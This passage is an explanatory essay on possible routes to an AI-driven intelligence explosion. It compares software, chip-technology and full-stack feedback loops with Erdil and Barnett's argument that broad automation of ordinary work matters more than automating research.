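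For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of all research inputs has produced about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys. This is consistent with Thorstad's figures, which imply that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times. The return will be lower if AI supplies the thinking but not the laboratories. For software, the estimate is only 1.2 doublings for each doubling of thinking, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

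The loops can also run at the same time. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 50% for a software explosion. They put it at 75% for an AI-technology explosion, which adds AI-designed chips, and at 90% for a full-stack explosion, which also adds automated chip production.

One explosion could lead into another. In what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario, software quickly becomes about a thousand times as efficient, a gain they equate to roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Progress then slows until the hardware loops speed it up again. In the gradual scenario, the first two loops are too weak, so progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as factories multiply. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build chips and factories much faster.

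The delays in the hardware loops might eventually become very short. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brainpower, in days. This shows that something can copy its own computing machinery quickly. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nobody knows how to make a chip factory that copies itself that fast.

### The case for broad automation

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI's main effect will come from automating ordinary work rather than research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attributed only 0.4 percentage points of that to formal research and development. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on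 research labour. AI that did ordinary work would therefore add far more to output than AI that did only research, and the larger economy could pay for more chips.

They also doubted that software could improve very far by itself. The computing used for experiments has grown about as fast as software efficiency, which suggests that ideas alone are not enough. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips were 0.7, as one study found for labour and equipment in American manufacturing, a software explosion would stop before research became ten times as efficient. With labour and chips equally important at the start, even unlimited labour would raise research output only about fivefold.

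Erdil and Barnett argued that research takes too broad a set of skills to be automated first. In support, they listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They called the spread of AI through ordinary jobs a "general automation explosion" and expected several waves of disruption in the labour market before growth took off.

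The skills argument is much stronger for medicine than for AI research, most of which happens on computers. An intelligence explosion depends on how much research can improve AI, and research's small share of past economic growth doesn't measure that. Automating shops and offices might well be the most valuable use of AI, but a company that wants better AI quickly can still put its models to work on research.

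The argument about experiments is harder to answer. Davidson and colleagues reply that the software loop runs faster and that companies will automate it first, so a software explosion would come before the others if it could happen at all. But speed alone doesn't determine how far it would go. Suppose a round of software improvement takes three months, while a round of factory building takes three years and triples the supply of chips. If every software round makes AI 20% more efficient, twelve rounds make it about nine times as efficient, a much larger gain than the factories bring. If the first round brings 20% but each later round brings only half the gain of the one before, twelve rounds add less than 50% in total, and the factories contribute far more.

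Events in 2026 favour the view that AI research speeds up early. METR found a doubling in speed at Anthropic while people still did most of the work in the economy. But a doubling is small enough to fit Erdil and Barnett's account too, since they allowed for software progress to accelerate and later run short of computing power.

Broad automation may be slow too. The economists Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth accelerates, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The tasks that people still do, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, hold back everything that depends on them. Erdil and Barnett use the same kind of reasoning against a software explosion, so they must also address it when they discuss the whole economy. They could reply that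 AI will eventually do all the tasks, unlike any technology in the historical record behind Jones and Tonetti's model.

### What each route would bypass and add

Decentralised development wouldn't skip any of the software milestones. Volunteers or a smaller company would still need AI that can code and do research, whether they trained it or downloaded it. They wouldn't need a leading company's permission, but they would have to gather enough chips for experiments and learn to make new discoveries.

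The industrial route could produce an explosion without first needing a superhuman coder or a superhuman AI researcher. Human researchers could keep improving algorithms at their usual pace while AI and robots supplied more and better chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology and production could together multiply computing power by 10¹¹, compared with an effective gain of 10¹² from software. At the recent growth rate of about threefold a year, the hardware gain would take 23 years, so a faster explosion would require AI to greatly speed up chip technology and production. An AI trained with that much computing power might well become a superhuman researcher, but the hardware gain would not have depended on it.

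In exchange, this route adds milestones that *AI 2027*'s software ladder doesn't require. AI would have to master chip design, including knowledge that specialists have never written down. Robots would have to build and repair factories, mines and power plants. For the production loop to run without people, robots would have to make every essential part. If they made everything in ASML's chip-printing machines except the mirrors, new machines would still depend on the people who made the mirrors. Ajeya Cotra's milestones for AI production cover this whole chain.

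Control would probably be more widely spread as well. A software explosion could happen in one American company's existing data centres, while better chips would also require cooperation from firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Davidson and colleagues expect a full-stack explosion to give a larger role to countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Governments would also notice thousands of new factories much more easily than a change in how a company uses the chips it already has.
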